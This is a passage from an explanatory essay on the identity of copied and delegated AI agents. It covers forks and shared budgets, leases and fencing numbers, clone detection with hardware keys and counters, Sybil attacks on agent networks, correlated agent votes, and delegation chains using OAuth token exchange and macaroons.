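Model replacement is the most debatable case. Zhao and Zhao moved one installed agent between a laptop and a desktop, then switched it from OpenAI's Codex with a GPT-5.6 model to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. The hashes of its identity and memory, the version of its body and 22 task numbers stayed the same. This shows that the records survived but provides little evidence about the agent's behaviour, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim otherwise. They point out that an authorised successor may behave differently and that an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly.

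Memory edits can also do more damage than the table suggests. Suppose the agent spends $200 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the company restores Monday's backup. If the agent tracks its budget in memory, its records now show $500 left to spend, including the $200 it has already spent. The Continuity Kernel, a design described in *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026), treats a restoration as a new step in the agent's history. The company chooses which parts of the state return to their old values, but permissions and revocations always keep their current ones, so an old backup can't revive a cancelled credential. He and Yu's list of protected fields does not include the amount already spent, so a company would have to add it or rely on the bank to track spending.

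### Two successors and one original

Copying raises a logical problem that moving and updating don't. Suppose a company copies agent A, and the copies B and C both keep running. B orders chairs and C orders toner, so their memories soon differ. If B and C are both identical to A, they are identical to each other. But the company can shut down B while C keeps running, so B and C are two agents and can't both be A. There is also no reason to identify A with one rather than the other, since both started from the same checkpoint.

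That leaves the possibility that A ended when the company copied it. This is odd, because if the company had started only B, B would have had the same connection to A, and everyone would have called it an ordinary migration.

B and C can both be instances of one configured agent, much as two printed copies can be the same book. The difficulty is with the individual agent, which has a history of orders, a budget and perhaps debts.

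The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the human version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both survivors wake up with that person's memories, character and intentions. Parfit argues that the original person is identical with neither survivor, but that this needn't be as bad as death. What matters in survival, in his view, is that memories, intentions and character carry over through the right kind of cause. One person can have this relation to two successors, even though one person can't be identical with both. If having one such successor would have been good enough, having a second doesn't remove anything that matters.

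The main objection is that Parfit gives up identity too quickly. David Lewis, replying to an earlier version of the argument in "Survival and Identity" (1976), held that two people were there all along and shared a single body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. Each survivor is then identical with someone who existed before, so what matters always coincides with identity. Lewis's view is consistent, but it is awkward for a supplier that has to send its bill on Monday, because the number of purchasing agents that day would depend on whether the company copies the agent on Wednesday.

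Parfit's answer seems more useful here, though it is incomplete. Both copies can have all of the agent's memories and skills, but they can't both have the same $300.

### Why no single criterion works

Each of the obvious ways to recognise an agent gives the wrong answer in some quite ordinary case.

| Criterion | Case it wrongly accepts | Case it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Another company's agent runs the same open-weight model | The company upgrades the model |
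| Same memory | Somebody loads a stolen backup | The company clears out old supplier records |
| Same key | The company copied the key along with the agent | Routine renewal replaces the key |
| Same lineage | Both branches of a fork descend from the original | The company loses the records of an authorised move |
| Same responsible owner | The company's payroll agent has the same owner | The company sells the department, agent included |

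Existing systems rely most on the key to decide which copy continues the agent, but as Otsuka and colleagues observe, copies of a key are cryptographically indistinguishable.

Memory alone can't determine which copy continues an agent, however thoroughly the copies are compared. In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu (2026) consider two claims to succeed an agent. Both present exactly the same state, but one is properly authorised and the other is signed by somebody who had no right to make the change. A test that examines only the state gets the same input both times, so it must accept both claims with the same probability.

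He and Yu also generated test cases from 24 types of change. A check of state similarity accepted 60% of the invalid cases, and a check of lineage alone accepted 80%. Their verifier, which also checks authority and supporting evidence, classified all 576 held-out cases correctly. Since they wrote both the rules and the cases, this mainly shows that the verifier follows its rules.

Combining several criteria helps against loss and theft. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that today's agents are fragile because their identity rests on a single memory store. It proposes spreading identity over several "anchors" so that it can survive the loss of one, as human identity survives some kinds of brain damage. But a full copy of an agent includes a copy of every anchor, so the anchors can't show which copy continues the agent. Zhao and Zhao also require the successor to have authority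 to continue. Somebody then has to decide which copy gets that authority.

### What happens to the remaining $300

The company needs to know who may spend the money, whose record a supplier should check, who owes what, and who must keep information confidential. These questions can have different answers, and the company may not need to decide which copy is the original.

Suppose again that the agent has spent $200 of its $500. The company copies it to clear a backlog, and both copies inherit the record that $300 remains. B buys a chair for $280, and C buys toner for $250. Each is within its limit, and both payments pass the bank's checks, yet the total is now $730. With n copies, the most they can spend is

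$200 + n × $300,

which is $800 for two copies and $3,200 for ten. No copy has disobeyed its instructions.

The company could give each copy $150. That would keep the total within $500, but neither copy could buy the $280 chair, even though the remaining $300 would cover it. Or the company could leave the $300 with B, and C would have to ask B for money. A shared account is usually better, and it works even if nobody decides whether B or C is the original. B asks the server that keeps the account to reserve $280, the server deducts it, and C's request for $250 fails because only $20 remains. The server must check the balance and deduct the money in one step, or both copies could read a balance of $300 at the same time and both make their purchases.

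Unfinished work needs a further precaution. If the agent was about to pay an invoice when the company copied it, both copies have that task in memory and each may pay. To prevent this, the agent gives each payment a unique number before sending it, and the bank ignores a second request with the same number. The agent must create the number before it is copied, or each copy would make up its own. Zhao and Zhao require such numbers where the outside service supports them. If the service can neither recognise a repeat nor confirm whether the first attempt succeeded, they would have the agent stop after a failure instead of retrying.

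### Reputation, debts and secrets

Suppose the agent had placed 2,000 good orders before it was copied. Those orders are evidence about both copies, because both start with the same model, instructions and memory. But a supplier that adds the two copies' records together would count each of those orders twice.

If both copies of an agent keep its record, a dishonest company could copy its agent, have one copy use the record to win a supplier's trust and cheat it, then delete that copy and keep using the other. Suppliers could protect themselves by counting any failure after the fork against both copies until the company shows that the cause was specific to one. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity. A supplier could then at least see when the code behind a reputation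 had changed.

An agent's debts should survive any copying. If copying an agent ended it, and its debts were its own, a company could cancel them by making a copy. At present, when an agent orders toner, the company or the employee owes the bill, so copying the agent changes nothing. The problem would arise if agents held money themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, who don't care which of them prospers, so Anna can give Betty everything she owns before a court seizes it. Two copies of an agent with the same goals could do this too, and much faster.

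The existing legal rule of joint and several liability would fit. It lets a creditor collect the full sum from any of the debtors, but only once. Arbel and colleagues would go further and have AI agents act through a registered entity that owns property and has human owners. Copying an agent inside that entity would not create new money or release anyone from a debt.

If the agent had learned a supplier's confidential discount before it was copied, both copies know it. The company will find it hard to prove that it has erased the discount from one of them, so the duty of confidentiality has to bind every copy. Keys are easier to handle because the company can cancel the old key and issue each copy a new one.

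People who work with an agent every day may apply yet another standard. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) argues that users judge whether an agent is still the same one from the cues they receive, so preserving its account and chat history is not enough. An employee could reasonably feel that her old assistant is gone even though its budget and debts are intact.

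Separate rules let the company claim the old reputation for a copy while denying that the copy is responsible for the old debts. Suppliers should be able to read the rules before any copying, and they could refuse to recognise a copy's reputation unless it also takes on the debts.

### Leases and fencing numbers

Some tasks can't be shared out like this. For example, only one copy should negotiate an exclusive annual contract or change the company's supplier register. For these tasks the company can use a lease, a time-limited right that a server grants to one copy at a time. The holder has to keep renewing the lease, so if it crashes, the lease runs out and the server can grant it to another copy.

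A lease alone isn't safe, because a copy can still send changes after its lease expires. Suppose B holds a 30-second lease when its machine freezes for a minute. The lease expires and C receives a new one. B then resumes and, before checking the time, sends a change it had prepared earlier. A fencing number guards against this. Each new lease comes with a higher number, say 33 for B and 34 for C, and the register stores the highest number it has received. Once C has made a change with number 34, the register rejects B's change, which carries 33.

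If B's late request reaches the register before C's first one, the register still accepts it because it has not yet received the number 34. The server can prevent this by sending the new number to the register before C starts work.

He and Yu's Continuity Kernel removes the old copy's right to write and raises the number before it activates the new copy. For a short time no copy has authority, so a crash during the handover can't leave two copies in charge. He and Yu had a program explore about 2.8 million states of a simplified model of the design, and it found no violation of their rules. But the search went only seven steps deep and left out network failures and storage faults.

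Zhao and Zhao built a working version with weaker protection between machines. In their main series of tests, all 14 copies that had handed over their work refused to run again. But no shared lock covers both machines, so an operator has to confirm that the new copy is inactive before restarting the old one. The numbers also protect only services that check them. Outside services such as Slack generally don't, so a copy that still has a working password for one can keep using it without a lease.

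The main drawback appears when the network splits. Suppose B runs in London, C and the lease server run in Dublin, and the connection between the cities fails. B can't renew its lease and has to stop when it expires, even though B still works and the employee in London is waiting for her toner. C can then take over in Dublin. With three lease servers and a rule that two must approve a lease, whichever side can reach two of them continues. If all three lose contact with one another, no copy gets a lease.

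Shorter leases reduce the wait after a crash, but they create more traffic and make brief network faults more disruptive. For example, a thousand agents renewing every ten seconds send 100 requests a second.

Money is again easier to handle than an indivisible task, such as an exclusive contract, because it can be divided between the copies. Of the remaining $300, the company could give B and C $50 each to spend without contacting anyone, and keep $200 in the shared account. Both copies could then still make small purchases during a split, and total spending could never exceed $500.

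### What is hard, and what to work on

When two copies start from the same checkpoint, no evidence could show which is the original, because there is no fact about which one is. The company, its contracts or the law must choose a rule for deciding which copy continues the agent. Applying that rule depends on trusting whoever runs the lease server, and outsiders can check the result only if there is a common format for recording it. A hard technical limit applies only during a network split, when no protocol can keep both sides working and also guarantee that only one copy acts as the continuation.

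A common lineage record would be a good place to start. Each entry could give the type of change, who authorised it, the starting state, what the successor inherits and the current fencing number. He and Yu's test has a useful third verdict, "indeterminate", for changes where required evidence is missing and nothing contradicts the claim. This matters because companies do lose records, and an innocent gap shouldn't be treated as fraud. It would be progress if two independent implementations gave the same verdicts on test cases that neither team had written, covering forks, restorations and incomplete histories. The record would still not show which running copy is entitled to use it, because anyone who copies the agent can copy its record too.

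Inheritance rules need testing against companies that want to cheat. Researchers could simulate owners who profit from overspending or shedding debts, let them copy, delete and merge agents freely, and count the payments made twice and the debts that nobody owes any more. Merging will probably be the hardest part. If B has approved a seller and C has blocked it, a cautious rule would keep the block, but many differences have no cautious option. Zhao and Zhao leave how to merge diverged memories as an open problem.

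Researchers need to study model replacement through experiments on agents' behaviour. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) reports a separate benchmark that installed 16 invented identities on each of three GPT-5.6 models. When asked directly, the agents named their immediate predecessor in all 48 cases. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, they named it in only one. The wording of the question explains part of this gap. For eight of the identities, explicit cues about what to include raised the number of descriptions with all three expected names from zero to seven. Even so, the result is another reason not to rely on an agent's answers about itself.

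The benchmark compared separate installations and did not follow one agent through a change of model, so that experiment is still needed. Researchers could replace only the model, replay a few hundred recorded orders, and compare the products, sellers and prices each version chooses. These choices are better evidence than grades from another model, because two models that graded the same answers in the benchmark differed by 12.5 percentage points on average. If the old version repeats its own choice on 98% of orders and the new model matches it on 97%, a supplier has some reason to carry over the agent's record for routine purchases. If the new model matches it on only 80%, the supplier should probably treat the agent as a newcomer, regardless of its lineage record.

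## Detecting unauthorised copies and counting agents

A lineage record doesn't help against secret copying. Suppose an intruder breaks into the company's server and copies the whole purchasing agent, including its instructions, its memory and the private key that signs its orders. Two agents could then place orders under the same name, and the supplier would have to try to tell them apart from their messages alone.

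### The cloning argument

The argument that the supplier can't tell these agents apart has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's whole state is data, which anyone with access can copy exactly.
2. If the state includes a secret, the copy has the secret too.
3. A remote check sends a challenge and examines the reply, and the reply depends only on the secret and the challenge.
4. At the moment of copying, the original and the copy would therefore answer every challenge alike, so no remote check can tell them apart.

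*AgentDID* (2026) uses a check of this kind, in which the agent signs a fresh random number with its secret key. The paper proves that an attacker has almost no chance of forging the signature, but a thief who has copied the key can produce genuine signatures.

The conclusion follows, and the premises hold for an ordinary agent whose key sits in a file, but they don't have to hold for every agent. A company can make the second premise false for copies it creates itself. *TClone* (2026), a system for forking an agent's live desktop environment, gives each branch a security profile with only the files and devices its task needs, so a branch that works in a browser doesn't get the cloud passwords. The profiles come from recordings of people using each application, so they miss some of the scripts that only agents run. If every authorised copy also gets its own key, two users sharing a key always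 means something has gone wrong.

A thief who copies an agent will take its secrets too. Stopping the thief requires either a key that nobody can copy or a supplier that keeps a record of earlier exchanges. The supplier could also check the network address, but legitimate agents change servers, and a thief inside the company's network would have the right address anyway.

### Keys that cannot leave the machine

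A security chip can create a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design for agents that relies on this ability, but nobody has fully implemented the design yet. A separate program on the agent's machine controls the chip, which holds a different key for each supplier. The agent asks this program for signatures and never handles a key. Suppliers also learn how well the hardware protects the key, on a scale from 0 (a key in ordinary software) to 3 (a trusted execution environment).

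The intruder who copied the disk on Friday now has an agent that can't sign anything. But the chip identifies a machine and provides little information about what is running on it, so two copies on the same machine could both request signatures. Ganesan's program refuses any process it didn't launch, though Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker where the operating system can't reliably show which process started which. The design also doesn't try to defend against intruders with administrator rights, who could presumably bypass the check.

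Hardware keys don't stop the agent's owner from making copies either. A company that wants a hundred copies can buy a hundred chips and register them all. Attestation doesn't prevent this. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a company can replicate protected environments across machines. Each machine would correctly attest that it runs the approved software.

A key that can't be copied can't be backed up, so it is lost if the chip fails. In Ganesan's design, keys never move, so an agent that goes from a laptop to the cloud gets a new credential there, with permissions no wider than the old one's. After a sudden failure, somebody has to register a new key, which requires a signature from the employee's passkey (a login key stored on her phone or computer). If the server fails at 2 a.m. and she wakes at 7, the agent is out of action for five hours.

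The company could keep a second machine ready with its own registered key. Recovery would be quick, but two machines could act for the agent at any time, and the company would need leases to keep one idle. People face the same choice with passkeys. A synchronised passkey still works after its owner loses a phone because other devices have the key too.

### What a counter reveals

A supplier can detect a copied agent, even when the agent's key is stored in an ordinary file, if each order carries a number one higher than the last and the supplier stores the highest number it has accepted. Suppose that on Friday evening the original agent and a thief's copy both have 41 as their last order number. On Saturday the copy orders a laptop with number 42, which the supplier accepts and stores. On Monday the original orders toner, also with number 42, and the supplier can see that this number has already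 been used.

The supplier now knows that two copies exist, but it can't tell which one is the thief's, because it would have received the same two numbers if the original had ordered first. In this case the thief's copy ordered first, so rejecting the later order would block the original and let the thief's copy continue.

WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, uses a counter that should rise each time a key is used. If it doesn't rise, the key may have been cloned, and the relying party decides what to do. Many synchronised passkeys send zero every time, which disables the check. Ganesan makes a rising counter compulsory and revokes the credential when it doesn't rise. This stops both copies of the agent, and an employee then registers a new key for the one she recognises. OAuth's security guidance describes a similar method for refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access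 tokens. The server replaces the refresh token at each use. If an old one is used again, the server cancels the current one because it can't determine which user is legitimate.

However, the copy goes unnoticed until the original next contacts the same supplier. At 200 evenly spaced orders a day, that takes about seven minutes at most, but if the agent orders once a week, the copy could go unnoticed for up to a week. If the thief can also shut down the original, the numbers never collide, so this method never detects the copy.

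They also don't collide if the thief orders only from suppliers the original no longer uses. Ganesan's design helps somewhat, because each signature includes a hash of the latest entry in the agent's log, and each entry contains a hash of the one before. After the copying, the two logs continue differently from the same entry, so two suppliers that compared them would discover the fork. Li, Krohn and colleagues applied the same idea to untrusted file servers in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository* (2004). They showed that a server that gives two users different histories must hide each user's later changes from the other, because either would notice the discrepancy on seeing them. If suppliers never compare logs, the thief can easily avoid detection. Ganesan would have the logs registered periodically with a public service, so that suppliers don't need to find one another.

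False alarms are the other difficulty. If the company restores its agent from Friday's backup, the agent will present 42 to a supplier that has already reached 47, just as a stolen copy would. *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues, 2020) describes the same tension in messaging apps. The researchers cloned a user's complete state in several apps and tried to impersonate the user. Most of the apps allowed it, although their underlying protocols should have prevented it. The researchers suspected that the apps were accepting devices that had fallen out of sync, for convenience. They also designed a protocol that tolerates some loss of sync and still detects clones, so allowing recovery does not always prevent detection.

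A company may also want to know whether a rival's agent descends from its own. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) tests hidden marks in an agent's harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. In one group of 50 copies, the marks survived in 47, even after a change of model. Someone with a random key could falsely claim a harness in 0.77% of tests, so a cheat who can try keys freely needs about 130 attempts. Comparing the claimed key with 100,000 others helps, because typically 437 of them matched as well as a lucky key, while at most 8 matched as well as the true owner's. Marks like these can establish descent, but they can't distinguish identical copies, which carry the same marks.

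### One owner with many agents

Clone detection checks whether the same key is being used in two places. It does not catch an owner who registers a thousand agents, each with its own genuine key, because no counter will ever repeat. This matters wherever agents vote, rate suppliers or build up a reputation.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted, voted and earned "karma", attracted wide attention in early 2026. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, or check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) reported the findings on 2 February.

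The 17,000 are owner accounts, and one person could have opened several. The average of 88 agents per owner could also mean that most owners have one agent and a few have many thousands. The open database contained every agent's API key, so an outsider could have voted with other people's agents. Even a rule of one agent per owner would not have produced an accurate count that week.

John Douceur explained why such counts fail in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In his model, participants know one another only through messages, and no trusted authority vouches for anyone. They can test one another only by demanding something costly, such as computation. Suppose a marketplace makes each new agent solve a puzzle that takes a cheap laptop one minute. Three things go wrong:

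- An owner with a thousand times the laptop's computing power can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and enter as a thousand agents.
- If the marketplace tests newcomers at different times, the laptop alone can enter as 1,440 agents a day.
- If any three members can vouch for a newcomer, an owner with three accepted agents can bring in as many more as it likes.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. For AI agents, the assumption of equal resources is even less realistic than it was in 2002, since anyone can rent computing power by the hour. The result doesn't apply to systems that have a central authority, such as a company that can list all its own agents. The difficulty is greatest where agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. *Risks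 and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls these settings open environments.

Ramil and colleagues require that no two agents share an identifier, but that isn't enough to count agents, because one owner can still collect a thousand identifiers. Their model hash doesn't help either, because every agent built from the same release has the same hash.

### What the remedies ask people to trust

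Each of the usual remedies brings back some authority, in a different form.

| Remedy | Whom the relying party trusts | How an owner can still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The registrar, to check who is behind each agent | Bribe or deceive the registrar |
| Stake | Whoever decides when an agent forfeits its deposit | Pay for many deposits |
| Proof of a human owner | The issuer, to give each person only one credential | Rent credentials from other people |

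A registrar is the simplest remedy, and it works well within one industry or country. But it can refuse honest applicants, and its records may reveal a lot about who uses which agents. Putting the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, protects the entries but doesn't check who made them. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation. It reports that only two of 13 Ethereum standards directly about AI or agents were final.

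Requiring a stake, or deposit, for each agent makes every agent cost money. At $10 each, an owner who wants to outvote 100 honest agents needs 101 agents and must deposit $1,010. If the deposit is returned after a month, the owner loses only the interest, about $4 at 5% a year. Deposits therefore deter only owners who expect to lose them, which requires someone to detect the cheating and prove it. They also favour the rich, who can afford more votes.

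A third approach counts the people behind the agents. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer gives an eligible person at most one. The holder has one pseudonym per service, and it differs between services, so a marketplace can detect her second account but can't link her activity to what she does on another marketplace. If her agents carried proof that they act for her, the marketplace could count all 88 as one voter.

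This is probably the best fit for social networks and public votes, but it suits companies less well. The purchasing agent's owner is a firm, and a firm with 5,000 employees could register its agents under its employees' credentials and count as 5,000 people. Several issuers could each give the same person a credential, and poor people might rent theirs out cheaply. Otsuka and colleagues call for something lighter than full proof of personhood and note that rate limits make Sybil attacks more expensive without proving that anyone is unique. A rate limit would still have helped Moltbook, which had none.

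A service can also cap influence directly. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a protocol for judging whether enough independent parties have adopted a set of rules. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which runs the underlying system. The protocol requires a minimum number of parties, spread over several independent clusters, and limits the voting weight of any one party or cluster. A waiting period gives others time to object. Together, these conditions make an attack harder than a simple head count would. However, only parties that have already passed a Sybil filter count towards the minimum, so the protocol depends on the filter it was meant to strengthen. The protocol also computes clusters from who endorses whom, so a patient owner might build several groups that appear unconnected.

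### When a hundred agents agree

Even if every agent in a vote has a different human owner, the agents may still have read the same web page. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows why nobody can discover this shared source from the agents' answers alone.

The proof of his Theorem 1 needs only two agents. A seller is either reliable or not, with equal odds beforehand, and each agent's report is correct with probability p. Both report that the seller is reliable. If the second agent copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the probability that the seller is reliable is p. If the agents investigated independently, the probability is

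p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

When two agents, each correct with probability p = 0.7, give the same answer, that answer is 70% likely to be correct if one copied the other and about 84.5% likely if they worked independently. Because the reports are identical, any rule based only on them must assign the same probability in both cases, even when each agent's accuracy is known exactly. That probability will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points, half the gap, in one of the two cases.

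Bara calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already received. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example if a company asks ten agents to summarise the same credit report and then mistakes their agreement for confirmation.

Suppose 100 agents vote on whether a seller is reliable, and each is right 70% of the time. Ninety of them share one model and one source and always answer alike, while the other ten investigate separately. If all 100 were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. But the 90 decide every vote, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. Counting only the other ten, with a coin toss for ties, would raise that to about 90%. Counting the 90 as one more vote alongside the ten would raise it to 92%.

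The error is worst when the groups disagree. Suppose the 90 call the seller reliable and the ten call it unreliable. If all the votes are treated as independent, the seller is practically certain to be reliable. But counting the 90 as one report makes the vote ten to one against the seller, and the odds that it is unreliable are then (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1.

Agents that share a source rarely produce exact copies of one another's reports. One may notice a figure that another missed, so a second reading can add something. For numerical estimates with equally correlated errors, Bara shows that m reports are worth

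m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two reports' errors. His experiments suggest a ρ of about 0.81 for copies of one model that read the same document. At that level, 90 reports are worth about 1.23 independent ones, and so are a thousand. The formula doesn't strictly apply to yes-or-no votes, but it suggests that counting the block as one voter was nearly right.

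In those experiments, a small language model worked out a fictional company's revenue from short invented memos. One method of combining its reports assumed that they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports, each on a separate memo, the rate was 93%, so the number of reports alone did not explain the drop. A method that allowed for the shared memo and the model's repeated mistakes kept the rate between 94% and 95%, though Bara decided to test it only after a simpler correction had proved inadequate.

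Software that grouped reports with similarly worded explanations and counted each group as one source did badly. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, whereas going from one real source to four changed it by 0.04, which could be chance. Bara chose the styles to mislead the software and tested one model on one kind of task, so other methods might do better on ordinary reports. The theorem still applies to those methods, so nobody who has only the answers can prove how many real sources produced them.

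Recording each agent's sources avoids that limit, but requires trusting whoever keeps the record. Agents that cite different documents may still depend on a common source that nobody recorded, and agents that run on the same model share its training data even when they read different documents. Owners also have a reason to hide what their agents have in common if independent reports are given more weight.

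Whether to count owners or separate pieces of evidence depends on what the agents are deciding. When they divide a budget or elect a representative, each owner should have a fair say, even if all the owners rely on the same source of information. For a factual question, such as whether a seller is honest, two separate investigations by one owner should carry more weight than a single rumour repeated by fifty owners.

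### Research on copies, owners and independence

Clone detection has to keep working when an agent legitimately moves to a new machine. The old machine could sign a handover that names the new key, after which the supplier would continue the count under the new key and refuse the old one. But a thief with the old key could sign a handover too, so the employee should have to approve it. *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which a protocol can detect a stolen secret without false alarms, and its methods are a good starting point. Testers could steal an agent's state at random moments before, during and after a move, and mix these thefts with honest crashes and restored backups. A good protocol would expose every copy by the time the original makes its next request, and would rarely revoke an honest agent. If 1,000 agents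 move each week, a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt ten of them.

Limits on influence should apply to owners, but they can reward an owner for posing as several. Suppose an owner's voting weight is the square root of its number of agents, so that 100 agents get ten votes. If the owner passes itself off as 100 owners with one agent each, it gets 100 votes. Under a rule of one vote per owner, the incentive is stronger because the same deception raises its votes from one to 100. Researchers should therefore test the limit and the ownership check together. They could give attackers a fixed budget and measure the share of influence they gain, along with the number of honest owners whom the system rejects or mistakes for a single owner. Progress would mean that doubling an attacker's budget no longer comes close to doubling its influence, while few honest owners are excluded.

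Agents' independence is easier to measure by comparing their mistakes than by comparing their wording. On questions with known answers, two agents that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 30% if they always erred together. If both are wrong on 20%, the correlation between their errors is (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.52. Distinguishing a joint error rate of 9% from one of 12% takes roughly 800 questions for each pair of agents. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs, but all of them can answer the same questions. The questions also have to resemble the real decisions, because agents that make different arithmetic mistakes may still trust the same false web page. A measure of independence would be worth using if it predicted how often a new group of agents reaches the right answer, even when owners deliberately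 made their agents look independent.

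## Tracing authority through a chain of delegations

A bank may know which agent is calling, and that nobody has copied it, but still not know whether anyone authorised the payment. Suppose the employee lets the purchasing agent spend up to $500. The purchasing agent asks the supplier-search agent to find toner for at most $300, and the supplier-search agent finds a cartridge for $250 and asks the payment agent to pay for it. The employee's authority has now passed through three delegations. The payment agent sends the payment request to the bank, which has an agreement with the employee's company but has never dealt with any of these agents.

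### What the bank needs to check

The bank needs to know who granted what to whom, within which limits, until when, and how someone can withdraw the grant. Vargas and colleagues put this in a seven-field record. The table shows the record for the first and last grants.

| Field | Employee to purchasing agent | Supplier-search agent to payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (whoever makes the grant) | The employee | The supplier-search agent, using authority it received |
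| Agent | The purchasing agent | The payment agent |
| Scope | Buy office supplies | Pay one toner supplier |
| Constraints | At most $500 | At most $250 |
| Validity | Until Friday evening | Until 14:05 today |
| Attenuation policy | May pass on a narrower grant | May not pass it on |
| Revocation handle | A grant number at the company's server | The same number, plus one of its own |

The attenuation policy determines how much of a scope the holder may pass on. Vargas and colleagues define it as an interior operator, a function α that takes a scope S and returns part of it. It never adds anything, so α(S) ⊆ S. If S lies within a larger scope T, then α(S) lies within α(T), and applying α a second time changes nothing. If every agent grants only what its policy allows, the scopes shrink or stay the same along the chain:

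S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁.

The seven fields describe a single grant, with no explicit reference to the previous one. To form a chain, each new record also needs a link to the one before it, such as a hash of the previous grant.

Vargas and colleagues also list eight properties that an identity system for agents should have, five of which concern delegation. Every action must fall within the delegation's scope and validity period. Scopes may only shrink from one hop to the next, and a verifier must be able to trace every hop back to the principal. A withdrawal must reach every hop within a stated time. Most of the proposals they reviewed had three to five of the eight properties, and none had all eight.

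### User and agent as separate claims

Part of this record already exists in the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a finished standard also known as RFC 8693. An agent sends the token it received to the authorization server, authenticates itself and gets a new token for the next service. The new token can name the employee as the subject (sub) and the agent as the actor (act), so the agent no longer has to pass itself off as her. Earlier actors go inside the current one. Without its issuer and expiry time, the payment agent's token for the bank might look like this:

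```
{
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "supplier-search-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor in the token is the current one, and the innermost is the oldest. The bank can read the whole chain, but the standard requires it to base its access decision only on the token's top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the bank knew that someone had hacked the supplier-search agent, it would have to ignore that agent's name in the token when deciding whether to grant access.

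The authorization server can refuse an exchange, and an optional entry called may_act lists who is allowed to act for the employee. This arrangement makes sense when one server issues every token, because that server can apply its own policy at each hop. But the bank then relies on that server for the entire history, since none of the earlier agents has signed anything in the token.

The entries for earlier actors contain only their identities, so the history lacks five of the seven fields: scope, constraints, validity, attenuation policy and revocation handle. The bank can't see whether the payment agent's token outlasts the grant behind it, or check whether each scope was narrower than the last. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, lists the lack of enforced narrowing as one of seven ways existing standards fail agents. The draft also cites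 "delegation chain splicing", a weakness in the exchange rules, reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026, that a compromised intermediary can exploit.

Counting the names in the chain doesn't reliably give the number of hops. If one agent exchanges its token twice, its name may appear twice, and the standard has no rule about whether servers should merge the entries.

### Following the $500 through an attenuating token

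*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting a server. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and one authentication code. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new code from it, using the current code as the key, and passes on the macaroon with the new code in place of the old one.

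Real macaroons compute the codes with HMAC, a keyed hash function too laborious to work by hand. A simpler rule that shows the principle is to add the new spending limit to the old code, square the sum, and keep the remainder after dividing by 3,233. The bank creates grant number 88 and derives a starting code of 1207 from a secret key.

| Who adds the restriction | Restriction | Calculation | Code passed on |
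|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | At most $500 | (1207 + 500)² mod 3233 | 916 |
| Purchasing agent | At most $300 | (916 + 300)² mod 3233 | 1175 |
| Supplier-search agent | At most $250 | (1175 + 250)² mod 3233 | 301 |

The payment agent receives the grant number, the three limits and the code 301, and sends them to the bank. The bank derives 1207 from its secret key, repeats the three calculations and also gets 301. It then applies every restriction, so the payment can be at most $250.

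Suppose the payment agent tries to spend more than it is allowed. If it deletes the last limit, the bank calculates 1175, which doesn't match the agent's code of 301. If it changes $250 to $400, the bank calculates 914, which doesn't match either. It can add a fourth limit of $10,000 and compute a valid code for it, but the $250 limit still applies. To remove the last limit, it would need the code 1175, which it never received. Computing 1175 from 301 requires undoing the squaring, and for large enough numbers nobody knows an efficient way to do this without the prime factors of the divisor.

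With a divisor as small as 3,233, the agent could try every possibility. The toy rule is also unsafe in other ways (a limit of $3,483 gives the same code as $250). HMAC doesn't have this flaw, and a 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gave formal security definitions for macaroons and studied several constructions, based on authentication codes and on certificates.

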